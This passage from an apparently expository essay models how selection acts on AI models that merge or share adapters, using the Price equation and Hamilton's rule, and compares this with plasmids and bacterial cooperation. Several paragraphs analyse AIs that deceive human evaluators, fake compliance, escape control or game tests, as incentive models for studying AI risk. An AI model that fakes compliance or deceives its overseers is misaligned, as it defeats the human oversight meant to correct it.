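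Even an agreed boundary between breeder and ecosystem is hard to apply to models that exchange parts. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, ask regulators to make this boundary measurable. They endorse Müller and colleagues' proposal to treat adapters, fine-tuned models and merges as genetic material, and want developers of high-impact agents to record where each part came from. They would also forbid agents to deploy themselves or acquire cloud computing on their own. A company could obey all of these rules for its own agents and still publish an adapter that thousands of other developers load into theirs. No breeder would control the adapter's spread, even though each copy would have a human breeder.

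## The mathematics of selection when competitors share parameters

In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks published his argument, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that it lacked "an actual model". Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without one. He wanted a model to include the fact that people spread and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while. He also wanted it to include contracts that tie an AI's rewards to its results, as employers do with staff. Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since few of them look for ruthless employees.

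Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses the equation to argue that Darwinian logic extends beyond biology, since it has no term for genes, but doesn't put any numbers into it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AI evolution mathematically, but uses the Price equation only to review the biological theory. Its model for AIs tracks the growth of lineages on a branching tree, which rules out "recombination, merging of codebases, or partial reuse of earlier systems". Neither paper covers competitors that share parameters, though the calculations for that case are not hard.

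### The Price equation

In the form given by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the trait, such as how often an agent bids honestly, and z̄ is its average in the population. An agent's fitness *w* is its contribution to the next generation relative to the average agent's. The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*), is the average change in the trait from parent to successor, weighted by the parent's fitness.

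Suppose one freight agent bids honestly 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, for an average of 50. Customers' orders lead to one new copy of the more honest agent and three of the other. The average among the copies is (80 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4, or 35 per cent, so the selection term is −15 points. If the developers then retrain every copy to bid honestly 10 points more often, the transmission term is +10 and the overall change is −5.

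The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything by itself. Critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone learning the game needs to know. He considers the equation useful because it defines selection in general and separates it from everything else that changes a population. Forecasting requires further assumptions about who competes with whom and what they inherit, and merging affects the forecast through these assumptions.

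Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. If all the models are alike, the variance is zero and selection has no effect, however large the rewards for being different.

### How merging can favour cooperation

The following example is this reference's own illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Models compete in random groups of *N*. Each model has a cooperativeness *z* between 0 and 1, and its expected number of copies in the next cycle is

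1 − *Cz* + *B* × (the group's average *z*)

A model that cooperates fully gives up *C* and produces a benefit *B*, which is split evenly among all *N* models in the group, including itself. With *N* = 5, *B* = 3 and *C* = 1, it gives up 1 and gets back only 3/5, so it would do better not to cooperate.

Selection acts in two directions here. More cooperative groups do better on average, by *B* − *C* for each extra unit of cooperativeness. Within a group, everyone receives the same benefit, so a model that cooperates more than its neighbours simply loses *C* for each extra unit. If *V*(between) is the variance among group averages and *V*(within) is the variance inside groups, cooperation increases when

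(*B* − *C*) × *V*(between) > *C* × *V*(within)

Adding *C* × *V*(between) to both sides and dividing by the total variance gives *RB* > *C*, where *R* is the between-group share of the variance. This is Hamilton's rule, where *R* is the relatedness of a model to its whole group, including itself. In random groups *R* is 1/*N*, which is 0.2 here. *RB* is then 0.6, which is less than the cost of 1, so selection favors selfishness.

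Now suppose that before each round of competition, every model moves a fraction *m* of the way toward its group's average. This leaves the group averages where they were, so *V*(between) doesn't change. But each model's distance from its group's average shrinks by a factor of 1 − *m*, so *V*(within) shrinks by (1 − *m*)². Relatedness becomes

*R* = (1/*N*) / [1/*N* + (1 − *m*)²(1 − 1/*N*)]

The table shows what happens in one cycle if half the models start as full cooperators and half as full defectors.

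| Fraction moved toward group average (*m*) | Variance left after merging | Relatedness (*R*) | Change in average cooperativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.050 |
| 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.33 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.025 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | +0.050 |

Without merging, average cooperativeness falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the models' average payoff falls from 2.0 to 1.9. With *m* = 0.5, *RB* is 1.5 and selection favours cooperation. Selection switches from favouring defection to favouring cooperation near *m* = 0.29. Merging takes away defectors' advantage over their neighbours, because a defector that merges with four cooperators becomes partly cooperative. In plasmid models, infection between neighbouring cells raises relatedness in a similar way.

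So selection arguments that assume separate competitors can get the wrong answer for competitors that merge. But the amount of merging needed is large, and it grows with the size of the group. Setting *RB* equal to *C* gives a threshold of

*m* = 1 − √[(*B* − *C*) / (*C*(*N* − 1))]

For 50 competitors with the same costs and benefits, the threshold is about 0.80. Light merging has little effect even in small groups. The merges between models of different sizes described earlier took 1 to 5 per cent from one parent, and in a group of five, *m* = 0.05 would raise relatedness only from 0.20 to 0.22.

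The example also assumes that behaviour moves in step with the weights, which trained networks don't guarantee.

### Who merges with whom

If every model merges with every other model, the differences between groups shrink along with the differences within them. Moving each model halfway to the population's average cuts both variances to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same and relatedness remains 0.2. Selection still favors selfishness, but it acts four times more slowly, with average cooperativeness falling by 0.0125 in the first cycle instead of 0.05. If the models move all the way to the average, they become identical, so selection stops and the population keeps the level of selfishness it started with, which may be high.

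Merging within groups also reduces variance, though more slowly, if the groups form afresh each cycle. At *m* = 0.5, each cycle leaves about 40 per cent of the previous variance, so only about 1 per cent remains after five cycles. Average cooperativeness rises from 0.50 to about 0.54 and then stalls. Jenkin's objection about blending inheritance applies to cooperation as much as to any other trait. Developers can keep selection going by fine-tuning their models in different ways between merges, but this will also produce new defectors.

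The benefit also depends on models competing against the same partners they merged with. If they merge in one set of random groups and compete in another, relatedness goes back to 0.2. This is a serious limitation for commercial AI. A company that averages several of its own models makes them more alike, but those models may deal mostly with other companies' agents, and merging in-house doesn't make them more related to those agents.

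Merging models within families could even make competition between families harsher. Suppose a market contains two equally large families of models, each merged until its members are identical, and every model deals only with the other family. Two models picked at random from the market match half the time, but a model never matches its partner. The earlier formula then gives a relatedness of (0 − ½)/(1 − ½) = −1. Gardner notes that negative relatedness led to a theory of spite, in which an organism harms itself to harm others. Here a model that loses 1 to make its rival lose 3 has a net score of −1 + (−1 × −3) = 2, so selection favours it.

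A developer may also have a reason to opt out of merging. Take a group of four cooperators and one defector with *m* = 0.5. If all five merge, the defector's cooperativeness rises to 0.4 and it earns 3.0. If it refuses while the other four go ahead as before, it earns 3.16, and they each earn 2.26 instead of 2.5. The defector's developer therefore gains by keeping its weights unchanged, even though the group as a whole would do better if everyone merged. Merging is not a guaranteed safeguard, because competition affects the decision to merge as well as the models.

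### Averaging and copying the winner

Developers have little reason to average their model with whatever other developers have built, and would rather take the best parts. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives the example of TikTok's competitors, which imitated it and pushed addictive short clips onto their own users.

Copying the winner can have the opposite effect from averaging. In an unmerged group of four cooperators and one defector, the shared benefit is 3 × 0.8, or 2.4. Each cooperator gives up its baseline of 1 and earns 2.4, while the defector keeps its baseline and earns 3.4. If every model copies the top scorer in its group, all five become defectors, and each earns 1 in the next round. Fully averaging the same five models would have given each a cooperativeness of 0.8 and a payoff of 2.6.

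A defector always outscores the cooperators in its own group, so after one round of copying, only groups that had no defectors still cooperate. If 90 per cent of the population cooperates at the start, only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of groups of five contain no defector, so cooperation drops to 59 per cent after one round.

High relatedness doesn't prevent this. After copying, every group is uniform and *R* is 1, higher than after averaging halfway. If the groups stay together for another round, the cooperative ones earn 3 and the others earn 1, which brings cooperation back up to 81 per cent. This is still below the original 90 because selection between groups only partly reverses the loss from copying. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how the models came to be related as well as how closely related they are.

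In the Price equation, this damage can appear in either the selection term or the transmission term, depending on which model counts as the parent. If each company's model is the parent of its own next version, all five models have one successor, and the fall in cooperation belongs to the transmission term. If the copied model is the parent, the defector has five successors and the cooperators have none, and the same fall belongs to the selection term. The equation requires every successor to have one parent, but the person applying it chooses which model that is. When models take parameters from one another, "selection favoured the defector" and "the others learned to defect" can therefore describe the same event.

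Having more models to copy makes the problem worse. If 90 per cent of models are cooperators, the chance that a group contains at least one defector is 41 per cent for a group of 5 and 88 per cent for a group of 20. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. When the agents' measure of success is wrong, a wider search leads them to the wrong behaviour faster, even as their measured performance improves.

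The result depends on whether developers compare the scores of individual models or of groups. The highest individual payoff in the example is 3.4, earned by a lone defector among cooperators, so a developer who searches the whole market for the best model will still pick a defector. But the group with the highest average payoff, 3.0, consists entirely of cooperators, so a developer who picks that group and copies one of its members will copy a cooperator.

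### A module that spreads while harming its host

So far, the models have exchanged behaviour in general. A module such as an adapter can also spread separately from the rest of the model, and may do so even if the models that carry it do worse. Imagine an adapter that makes an agent's demonstrations look impressive, so developers readily install it, but also slows the agent down and loses it some contracts. Say that carriers leave 3 per cent fewer copies than other agents, and that while the adapter is rare, installation in new agents increases the number of carriers by 5 per cent each cycle. The number of carriers, relative to the rest of the population, is then multiplied by

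(1 − 0.03) × (1 + 0.05) = 1.0185

The adapter's share grows by about 1.85 per cent a cycle and doubles in about 38 cycles. With agents as the parents, the Price equation splits this growth into a selection term of −3 per cent of the adapter's current share and a transmission term of +4.85 per cent. Selection among agents reduces the adapter's share every cycle, but transmission more than offsets the loss.

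This is a transmission advantage like that of the *t* gene in mice. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* allows for something similar, warning that its growth formulas for lineages don't apply to every trait because a trait can also gain carriers from outside the lineage. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives the cultural example of Nazism, which its believers spread even though it led to the deaths of millions of Germans.

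The adapter can keep spreading after it becomes common. Transfer slows because fewer agents are left to convert, but selection against the adapter also weakens because fewer agents without it are left to outcompete its carriers. If installation depends on how often carriers meet non-carriers, the adapter goes from 1 per cent of agents to 99 per cent in a little under 500 cycles. By then, nearly every agent is 3 per cent less successful than it would be without the adapter. An adapter that reduced its host's success by more than about 4.8 per cent would die out instead, since 1.05 multiplied by anything below 0.952 is less than 1.

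A module that makes its host generous to other agents can spread in the same way as one that makes its host selfish, if it reduces its host's success by the same amount and gains as much from transfer. Transfer makes a trait's spread depend less on how well its hosts do, whether the trait helps or harms other agents.

### Humans are outside the merging pool

Humans have no weights to average with an AI's, so merging cannot raise their relatedness to the models. Suppose a trait makes a model help people in a way that lowers its own fitness, and the people give nothing back. In the illustration, this is the case where *B* = 0, so *RB* is zero however large *R* becomes, and the trait declines. Merging within groups at *m* = 0.5 makes the initial decline 60 per cent smaller, because it leaves less variation for selection to act on, but the trait still declines.

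People can reward the models that help them, as Cowen suggested. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) contains the model closest to his first request. In it, an AI can give up part of its resources to provide a service to humans, and humans can support the AIs that do so. If humans support helpful and unhelpful AIs equally, selection never favours helping. This holds even if the help makes people richer and better able to support AIs in general, because the unhelpful AIs share that benefit without giving up any resources.

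When humans do discriminate, full helpfulness wins if

(2*s* − 1) × reward ≥ cost

where *s* is the probability that a helpful AI gets the reward, and an unhelpful one gets it with probability 1 − *s*. Lo and Zhao point out the resemblance to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of the reward in place of relatedness. If helping costs an AI 10 per cent of its output and the reward is worth 20 per cent, 80 per cent accuracy is enough, because 0.6 × 20 is 12. At 70 per cent accuracy the expected advantage is only 8, which doesn't cover the cost.

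Some helpfulness can survive even then, because a failure in shared weights or infrastructure may hit every copy in a lineage at once, and humans may choose to restore the lineages that have helped them. Selection favours AIs that help half the time if the chance of such a failure is 5 per cent per cycle, helping reduces fitness by 10 per cent, humans judge helpfulness perfectly and AIs can't restore themselves. That incentive weakens as AIs become able to recover on their own. People may also stop making the effort to tell good AIs from bad ones, since everyone shares the benefit whether or not they contribute.

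*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AIs whose fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving their human evaluators. Selection pushes both to their maximum if they evolve independently, fitness has an upper limit, and every program has some chance of leaving exact copies of itself. The model supports Cowen's point that human choices belong in the argument, but not his optimism about AIs that evolve to please people, because pleasing people is not the same as helping them. The suggested remedy is to allocate computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though AIs might still find ways to game the tests.

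Harsher punishment can also favour AIs that fake compliance. Lo and Zhao give an example in which evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of AIs, real compliance reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, faking it reduces growth by 15 per cent and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. Compliance gives the highest growth only if the penalty for apparent misbehaviour is between about 12 and 56 per cent of an AI's growth. Below that range, open misbehaviour does better. Above it, faking does better than complying, because evaluators sometimes penalise honest AIs by mistake but never penalise successful fakers.

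Lineages in Lo and Zhao's model don't exchange weights, but the earlier calculation suggests how exchanging them would change the incentives. Suppose customers of a freight exchange can't tell which of its five agents cheated them, but bring it more business when they notice that it is honest overall. If honesty costs an agent 1 and brings in 3, shared among the five, the calculation is the same as for cooperation among models. Honesty declines without merging and spreads once *m* exceeds about 0.29. Merging can therefore help humans when they reward a group as a whole and the group's members merge with one another. Selection still depends only on the business customers bring, not on their welfare.

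Transfer between lineages can instead make human penalties less effective. Suppose a bluffing adapter makes its host 2 per cent more successful. Without transfer, a penalty of just under 2 per cent of the host's growth cancels the advantage. If the adapter also gains 5 per cent a cycle from installation in new hosts, the penalty has to reach about 6.6 per cent. The same gain would let an honest adapter spread without any human reward, even if it made its host 3 per cent less successful. Which adapter spreads therefore depends partly on which one developers choose to install.

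## Evidence from bacteria: does gene sharing favour cooperation?

The calculations for models that merge or copy from one another have a counterpart in biology that researchers can test in living cells. The earlier example of a rare plasmid suggests that gene transfer can favour genes for cooperation that selection would eliminate if they were on the chromosome. Early theory, a survey of genomes and a set of laboratory experiments supported this idea, but most later evidence counts against it, at least as a general explanation of why bacteria cooperate.

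### Public goods and cheats

Besides siderophores, which scavenge iron, bacterial public goods include enzymes that destroy antibiotics outside the cell and toxins that break open the cells of an infected animal. Secreting proteins like these drains a cell's resources, because it can't easily recycle their amino acids as it can those in the proteins it keeps. *Horizontal Gene Transfer of the Secretome Drives the Evolution of Bacterial Cooperation* (Teresa Nogueira and colleagues, 2009) reports a sign of this burden in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, whose secreted proteins use amino acids that take less energy to make than those in even the proteins it makes in the largest quantities.

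One mutation that breaks the gene is enough to turn a producer into a cheat. In a well-stirred flask, the cheat gets as much iron as every other cell without using resources to make siderophores, so its descendants take over and siderophore production collapses. Bacteria that grow in one place have some protection, because a dividing cell surrounds itself with its descendants, which carry the same genes. This fits the experiments that Dewar and colleagues review, in which several species kept producing public goods when researchers grew close relatives together and stopped when relatedness was low. The dispute is about whether plasmids favour cooperation beyond the effect of this ordinary kin selection.

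### The case for plasmids

In 2001 the biologist J. Smith modelled a plasmid that carries the gene for a public good. A cheat that catches the plasmid starts producing, so infection keeps turning cheats back into cooperators. Mc Ginty, Rankin and Brown (2011), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer and The Evolution of Bacterial Cooperation*, restate the model and find that the plasmid can invade a population of cheats if

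transfer rate > cost of cooperating + cost of carrying the plasmid + rate of plasmid loss

In their simulations, cooperating reduces fitness by 0.175, carrying the plasmid reduces it by 0.15 and the loss rate is 0.0001, so transfer has to exceed about 0.33. A plasmid is lost when a cell divides and one daughter gets no copy. *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics* (Hernández-Beltrán, San Millán and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance of a plasmid-free daughter as 2^(1−*n*) if each of the cell's *n* copies goes to either daughter at random. The chance is 1 in 16 for five copies and 1 in 512 for ten.

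Smith's condition doesn't include the benefit of cooperation, so a plasmid that transfers fast enough will spread whether or not its gene helps neighbouring cells. Scott and colleagues object that infection could equally spread a gene that makes cells red or makes them swim in circles, so infection can't explain why plasmids would carry cooperative genes in particular.

Nogueira and colleagues made a better argument, based on relatedness instead of infection. They modelled small groups of cells with some migration between them. In groups of 50, with a tenth of the cells migrating each generation, relatedness is about 0.08 without gene transfer. Transfer within the group raises relatedness at the mobile gene by making neighbours more alike there, while gene loss lowers it. The model therefore predicts that cooperative genes will be more common in the parts of the genome that move most.

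To test the prediction, they took 20 *E. coli* genomes and one from a close relative, and used software to predict where each protein ends up. They used proteins that leave the cell or sit on its outer surface as a proxy for public goods. They excluded genes present in every strain, since these rarely move. Among the remaining genes, those for such proteins made up 15 per cent of genes on plasmids, 8 per cent in the chromosome's hotspots for gene transfer, and 5 per cent elsewhere on the chromosome. The genes for secreted proteins also tended to lie near toxin–antitoxin pairs. The toxin outlasts its antidote, so a cell that loses both genes dies. This would also kill cells that lost a neighbouring cooperative gene along with the pair.

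The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from bacteria that are almost a single species. Nogueira and colleagues also acknowledge the alternative explanation that secreted proteins help bacteria only in some environments, so bacteria often gain and lose the genes for these proteins for reasons unrelated to cheats.

The experimental support came in 2014. *Mobile genetic elements are involved in bacterial sociality* (Dimitriu, Misevic and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers built bacteria in which they could control public goods and plasmid transfer separately. They took the genes for a public good from *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and the transfer machinery from a well-known *E. coli* plasmid. A helper plasmid supplied the machinery but could not transfer itself, so the researchers could choose which other plasmids transferred. Fluorescent markers let them count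 each type of cell and track transfers.

Smith's mechanism works in the short term, until a mobile cheat appears. In well-mixed cultures, a mobile producer gene did well against cheats whose genes could not move, because transfer largely made up for the fitness lost to production. But when the cheats' version of the plasmid could move too, producers declined even faster than with no transfer.

The researchers then divided the bacteria into two well-mixed cultures, one with more producers than the other. Transfer helped producers even though both versions could move. The producers' share did not rise within either culture, but the culture with more producers grew faster, and transfer widened the gap. In an invented example, two cultures of 100 cells start with 80 and 20 producers. The first grows to 1,000 cells, 75 per cent of them producers, and the second to 200, 15 per cent of them producers.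 The producers' share has fallen in each culture but risen from 50 to 65 per cent overall.

In simulations, Dimitriu and colleagues found that plasmids had to spread within the cultures to affect relatedness and cooperation. When plasmids jumped between cultures instead, they still invaded, but both effects disappeared. The experiments also used transfer rates at the high end of the natural range and began with plenty of plasmid-free cells. Both choices favour the hypothesis, although transfer and secretion probably reduced the fitness of the engineered bacteria more than they do in wild ones.

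### Plasmids that cheat

Smith's model left out plasmids without the cooperative gene. Mc Ginty and colleagues added one, called a null plasmid. A single damaging mutation can turn a cooperative plasmid into a null one, so the null plasmid is an obvious competitor. Carrying either plasmid reduces the host's fitness by 0.15, but a host with the null plasmid avoids the further reduction of 0.175 from producing the public good.

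In a well-mixed population, the null plasmid outcompetes the cooperative one, so the contest between cooperators and cheats on the chromosome recurs among plasmids. With a benefit of 0.55, the model's formulas give a population of about 1.22 if every cell has the cooperative plasmid and 0.85 if every cell has the null one, where 1 is what the habitat supports with no plasmids and no cooperation. The cooperative population is over 40 per cent larger, yet a single null plasmid can invade it and replace the cooperative plasmid.

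Removing plasmid incompatibility delays the cheats' takeover but does not prevent it. Two plasmids are incompatible if they share an origin of replication, the DNA sequence at which copying starts, because they compete for the cell's copying machinery and cannot persist in the same cell. A cell with a null plasmid therefore cannot acquire the cooperative one. Mc Ginty and colleagues tested whether this explained the cheats' success by letting cells hold both. Cooperation returned at first, because cells with a null plasmid could now acquire the cooperative plasmid as well. But then a second null plasmid appeared, compatible with the first, and cells with two null plasmids replaced those with one of each.

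Cooperation did survive in a version with many separate patches of habitat. Mc Ginty and colleagues assumed that cooperative patches send out more colonists and die out less often, so groups of cooperators could spread faster than cheats took them over. Cooperative plasmids could even become the dominant type, provided that null plasmids did not transfer faster. But cooperation also survives in patches when the gene is on the chromosome, so much of the effect is due to the patches rather than to gene transfer.

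### Rare and cooperative, or common and selfish

Scott and colleagues studied relatedness over the whole course of a plasmid's spread. Their model uses the life cycle described earlier, with *N* founder cells in each patch and a transfer probability of β. Cells can also lose their plasmid with probability *s*, and cooperative and cheating plasmids compete for hosts.

In their main example, *N* is 20, producing the public good costs 0.1 and its benefit is 1.435. Relatedness on the chromosome is 1/20, or 0.05. Hamilton's rule requires relatedness above 0.1/1.435, which is about 0.07, so selection eliminates a cooperative gene on the chromosome.

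A rare plasmid can pass the test. If β is 0.95, the carriers' share of a patch rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.095. This is also the relatedness at the plasmid gene while it is rare, and it exceeds 0.07, so the cooperative plasmid spreads. Its spread gradually removes the conditions it needs, because fewer plasmid-free cells are left to infect, although the chance that such a cell's partner passes on its plasmid is unchanged. Scott and colleagues measure this effect by multiplying β by the local share of plasmid-free cells. In this example the result is about 0.90 when plasmids are very rare, 0.45 when half of all cells have one and 0.09 when nine in ten do.

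If cells never lose plasmids, gene transfer helps cooperation invade but does not sustain it, because transfer stops once every cell has a plasmid. Relatedness then falls back to 0.05, below the 0.07 that cooperation requires, and cheating plasmids replace cooperative ones.

Plasmid loss can prevent this by supplying new plasmid-free cells. If loss is fast enough, relatedness stays above the 0.07 threshold and all the remaining plasmids are cooperative. But fast loss also keeps plasmids rare, so few cells cooperate. When loss is slower, plasmids become common, relatedness falls below the threshold, and none of the plasmids are cooperative. Scott and colleagues conclude that plasmids become "rare and cooperative, or common and noncooperative".

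Plasmids add a low or intermediate amount of cooperation in a middle range of conditions, where transfer is rapid, loss is moderate and founders are few. Even that may be an overestimate, because the model leaves out chromosomal mutations that would switch off the plasmid's gene for cooperation. The chromosome has many more genes in which such mutations could arise than the plasmid has to counter them.

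An experiment with *Salmonella* fits the same account. In *Impact of horizontal gene transfer on emergence and stability of cooperative virulence*, Bakkeren, Gül and colleagues (2022) took a cooperative trait that helps the bacteria cause disease and put it on a plasmid that could transfer itself. According to Scott and colleagues, this helped the trait to invade, but the trait was stable only with strong bottlenecks, when very few cells started each new population. Bottlenecks make neighbours close relatives, which would favour cooperation even without a plasmid.

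### Where bacteria keep their cooperative genes

If plasmids generally favoured cooperation, the pattern in *E. coli* should recur across bacteria. Dewar, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmids do not consistently stabilize cooperation across bacteria*, looked for it in 1,632 genomes from 51 species, using the same kind of software to identify secreted proteins. Genes for these proteins were relatively more common on plasmids in 26 species and on chromosomes in 25. They were three times more common on plasmids in the anthrax bacterium, and three times more common on the chromosome in the hospital pathogen *Acinetobacter baumannii*. *E. coli* did show the pattern Nogueira and colleagues had found, but it was not typical.

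They also divided plasmids into those that can transfer themselves, those that need another plasmid's machinery, and those that cannot move by conjugation. The hypothesis predicts more genes for secreted proteins on the more mobile plasmids, but they found no consistent trend.

Two earlier surveys of many species had supported the hypothesis because they treated each genome as independent evidence. But genomes of one species are alike because they share ancestors, and databases contain far more genomes of some species than of others. When Dewar and colleagues analysed their own data the same way in 2021, they too got a highly significant result, but it disappeared once they allowed for shared ancestry and the number of genomes per species.

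The 2021 study counted secreted proteins, so it missed siderophores, which are not proteins and are built by enzymes that stay inside the cell. In 2024 Dewar and colleagues therefore used a new program that also recognises genes for making such molecules and genes with other known cooperative functions. They applied it to 4,648 genomes from 146 species and found that plasmid genes were slightly less likely than chromosomal genes to be cooperative. An average genome had 6 cooperative genes on plasmids and 87 on the chromosome, and after statistical adjustment about 98 per cent of cooperative genes were chromosomal.

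The 98 per cent figure is not very striking, because about 96 per cent of all genes are on chromosomes, but it does show that most bacterial cooperation persists without help from plasmids. The small deficit of cooperative genes on plasmids is also hard to interpret. Secreted proteins alone showed no significant difference, so the deficit comes from more complex traits, such as those that need a set of genes working together. Dewar and colleagues suggest that transfer could break up such sets, which would keep genes for complex traits off plasmids whether or not they are cooperative.

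Genome comparisons can show whether transfer has favoured cooperation on average, but they cannot rule out that effect for a particular gene or habitat. Some biologists still think transfer matters. Lee, Eldakar and colleagues (2022), in *Bacterial cooperation through horizontal gene transfer*, call it an important way of enforcing cooperation. In an August 2026 review, *Cooperative antibiotic resistance in bacteria*, Wang, Cyriaque and Madsen write that transfer may raise relatedness between neighbours and stabilise cooperation, particularly because many resistance genes are on plasmids that can transfer themselves.

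Antibiotic resistance is the most promising case for the hypothesis, but it has other explanations. Many resistant bacteria make β-lactamases, enzymes that destroy penicillin and related drugs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative antibiotic resistance facilitates horizontal gene transfer*, compared plasmids with and without the gene for one of these enzymes. Plasmids that lacked the gene did moderately better without the antibiotic, but bacteria carrying them were badly outcompeted when it was present. Most β-lactamase works inside the producer's own outer layers, so the producer benefits first, and selection can favour the gene even if the neighbours are unrelated. A cell also often has many copies of a plasmid but only one chromosome, so a plasmid gene can produce more of the enzyme. Dewar and colleagues point out that this could put resistance genes on plasmids even if transfer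 played no part.

### What changes if a host can replace its module

Scott and colleagues' argument depends on hosts becoming closed to new plasmids. AI models have no equivalent of plasmid incompatibility. An operator can replace one adapter with another, or average the two, even if every model on the market already has an adapter. *The effect of competition and horizontal trait inheritance on invasion, fixation* makes the related point that plasmid models assume one-way transfer, from carriers to non-carriers.

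 In general, as that 2015 paper notes, transfer can run both ways between two variants, and one direction may be faster than the other.

Suppose 20 freight agents share one exchange, with the same cost of 0.1 and benefit of 1.435. Each agent has an adapter, and some adapters make their agents bid honestly, which attracts customers to the whole exchange. Before each round of business, each agent has a 95 per cent chance of replacing its adapter with a copy of the adapter of another agent picked at random. Some adapters end up in several agents and others disappear. Any two agents then have about a 5 per cent chance of holding copies of the same adapter, so an agent's relatedness to the whole group, including itself, rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 0.10.

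This is above the required 0.07 and stays there however common the honest adapter becomes. For plasmids in the same conditions, it would fall back to 0.05. Averaging has a similar effect. By the formula for merging within groups, each model needs to move only about 16 per cent of the way toward the group's average to reach 0.07. So the trade-off between being common and being cooperative need not apply to AI models. Nogueira and colleagues' relatedness model is closer to this case than later plasmid models, because they adapted it from theories of culture, in which people can replace one habit with another.

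But a selfish adapter can replace an honest one just as easily. The example favours honesty only because agents copy at random. If they copy whichever agent earned most, they will tend to copy the cheat. Mc Ginty and colleagues' result for compatible plasmids is also a reason for caution, since cheats still won in a mixed population when cells could take in a second plasmid. Developers can also produce cheats faster than mutation does. A company that wants an adapter's bargaining skill without its honesty can retrain it.

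Group size also matters. One round of random replacement can at most roughly double relatedness, so in a group of 1,000 it would rise only from 0.001 to 0.002.

The condition that Dimitriu and colleagues identified may be the hardest for AI to meet. Conjugation requires two cells to touch, so bacteria mostly share plasmids with the same neighbours that share their public goods. A developer can download an adapter from anywhere, and the agent that receives it may never interact with the agent it came from. If adapters spread evenly across the market, relatedness doesn't rise, just as it doesn't when every model merges with every other.

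New base models could temporarily make AI more like the bacterial case. When a vendor replaces a base model and the old adapters stop working, every agent on the new base is like a cell without plasmids. In Dimitriu and colleagues' simulations, transfer helped cooperation most when a few carriers entered a population without plasmids. A cooperative adapter would therefore have its best chance soon after a new base appears, if it spreads first among agents that interact with one another.

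### Cooperation among bacteria and harm to people

Bacterial public goods often harm the people the bacteria infect. Bacteria that make β-lactamase can protect other species nearby, which makes treatment with penicillin-like drugs more likely to fail. The toxins of the *E. coli* strain O157:H7 do not affect cattle but can make people dangerously ill. A patient may even be better off if the bacteria cheat one another. Mc Ginty and colleagues cite experiments in which infections that depend on siderophores were less severe when the bacteria were less closely related.

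Some proposed treatments would exploit this. Dimitriu and colleagues suggest that blocking conjugation with drugs could make bacteria less harmful as well as slow the spread of resistance. Mc Ginty and colleagues discuss introducing plasmids that undermine an infection or make it sensitive to antibiotics again, though the bacteria might evolve to reject them.

Harmless gut bacteria also secrete public goods, so cooperation among bacteria does not always make them dangerous. Nogueira and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of secreted proteins between harmless and disease-causing *E. coli*, apart from a small group of proteins that bacteria inject directly into host cells. How much these bacteria invest in helping one another is therefore a poor predictor of whether they harm their human host.

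## What selection acts on when genes or model parts move between hosts

A plasmid and the chromosome can benefit from different behaviour by the bacterium that carries them, so predicting what the bacterium will do requires knowing which of them selection is acting on. Biologists can often work this out from DNA by checking whether a successful gene spread with the rest of its genome or without it.

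### When one gene spreads without its genome

A selective sweep happens when a useful variant spreads until nearly every member of a population has it. In a genome-wide sweep, the variant passes only from mother cell to daughter, so the rest of the first carrier's genome spreads with it and the population loses most of its other genetic variety. In a gene-specific sweep, cells also swap stretches of DNA (recombination). The variant can then enter many different genomes, so the population stays varied everywhere in the genome except near the variant.

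In theory, the outcome depends on how fast cells recombine compared with how strongly selection favours the variant. *What Is Speciation?* estimates that in microbes, any one place in the genome is exchanged less than once per million generations, and that a useful gene gives an advantage of more than 0.1 per cent. In a population of a million cells, a gene with a 0.1 per cent advantage takes about 14,000 generations to spread from one cell to half the population. At one exchange per million generations, a carrier's line has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of swapping a given stretch of DNA elsewhere in the genome during that time. On these figures, almost the whole genome should spread with the gene.

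The ocean bacterium *Vibrio cyclitrophicus* does not fit that prediction. For *Population Genomics of Early Events in the Ecological Differentiation of Bacteria* (2012), Shapiro, Friedman and colleagues sequenced 20 strains, 13 from large particles in seawater and 7 from small ones. At 725 positions in the DNA, every large-particle strain had one letter and every small-particle strain had another. All 725 were in 11 small patches of the genome, with more than 80 per cent of them in three patches. At 28,744 other positions, the variants were mixed across the two habitats. The strains had swapped so much DNA that no single family tree fitted more than 1 per cent of the genome they all shared.

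An old genome-wide sweep could have left the same pattern if later recombination had mixed up everything except a few patches. Shapiro and colleagues think this less likely, because three of the four main clusters of habitat-specific positions varied unusually little within a habitat, which suggests they arrived recently and spread fast. *Vibrio* also has two chromosomes, and a version of the second seems to have swept through five of the seven small-particle strains without the first. Of the 796 positions that set those five strains apart, 790 were on the second chromosome. A sweep can therefore carry a piece of DNA that is larger than a gene but much smaller than a genome.

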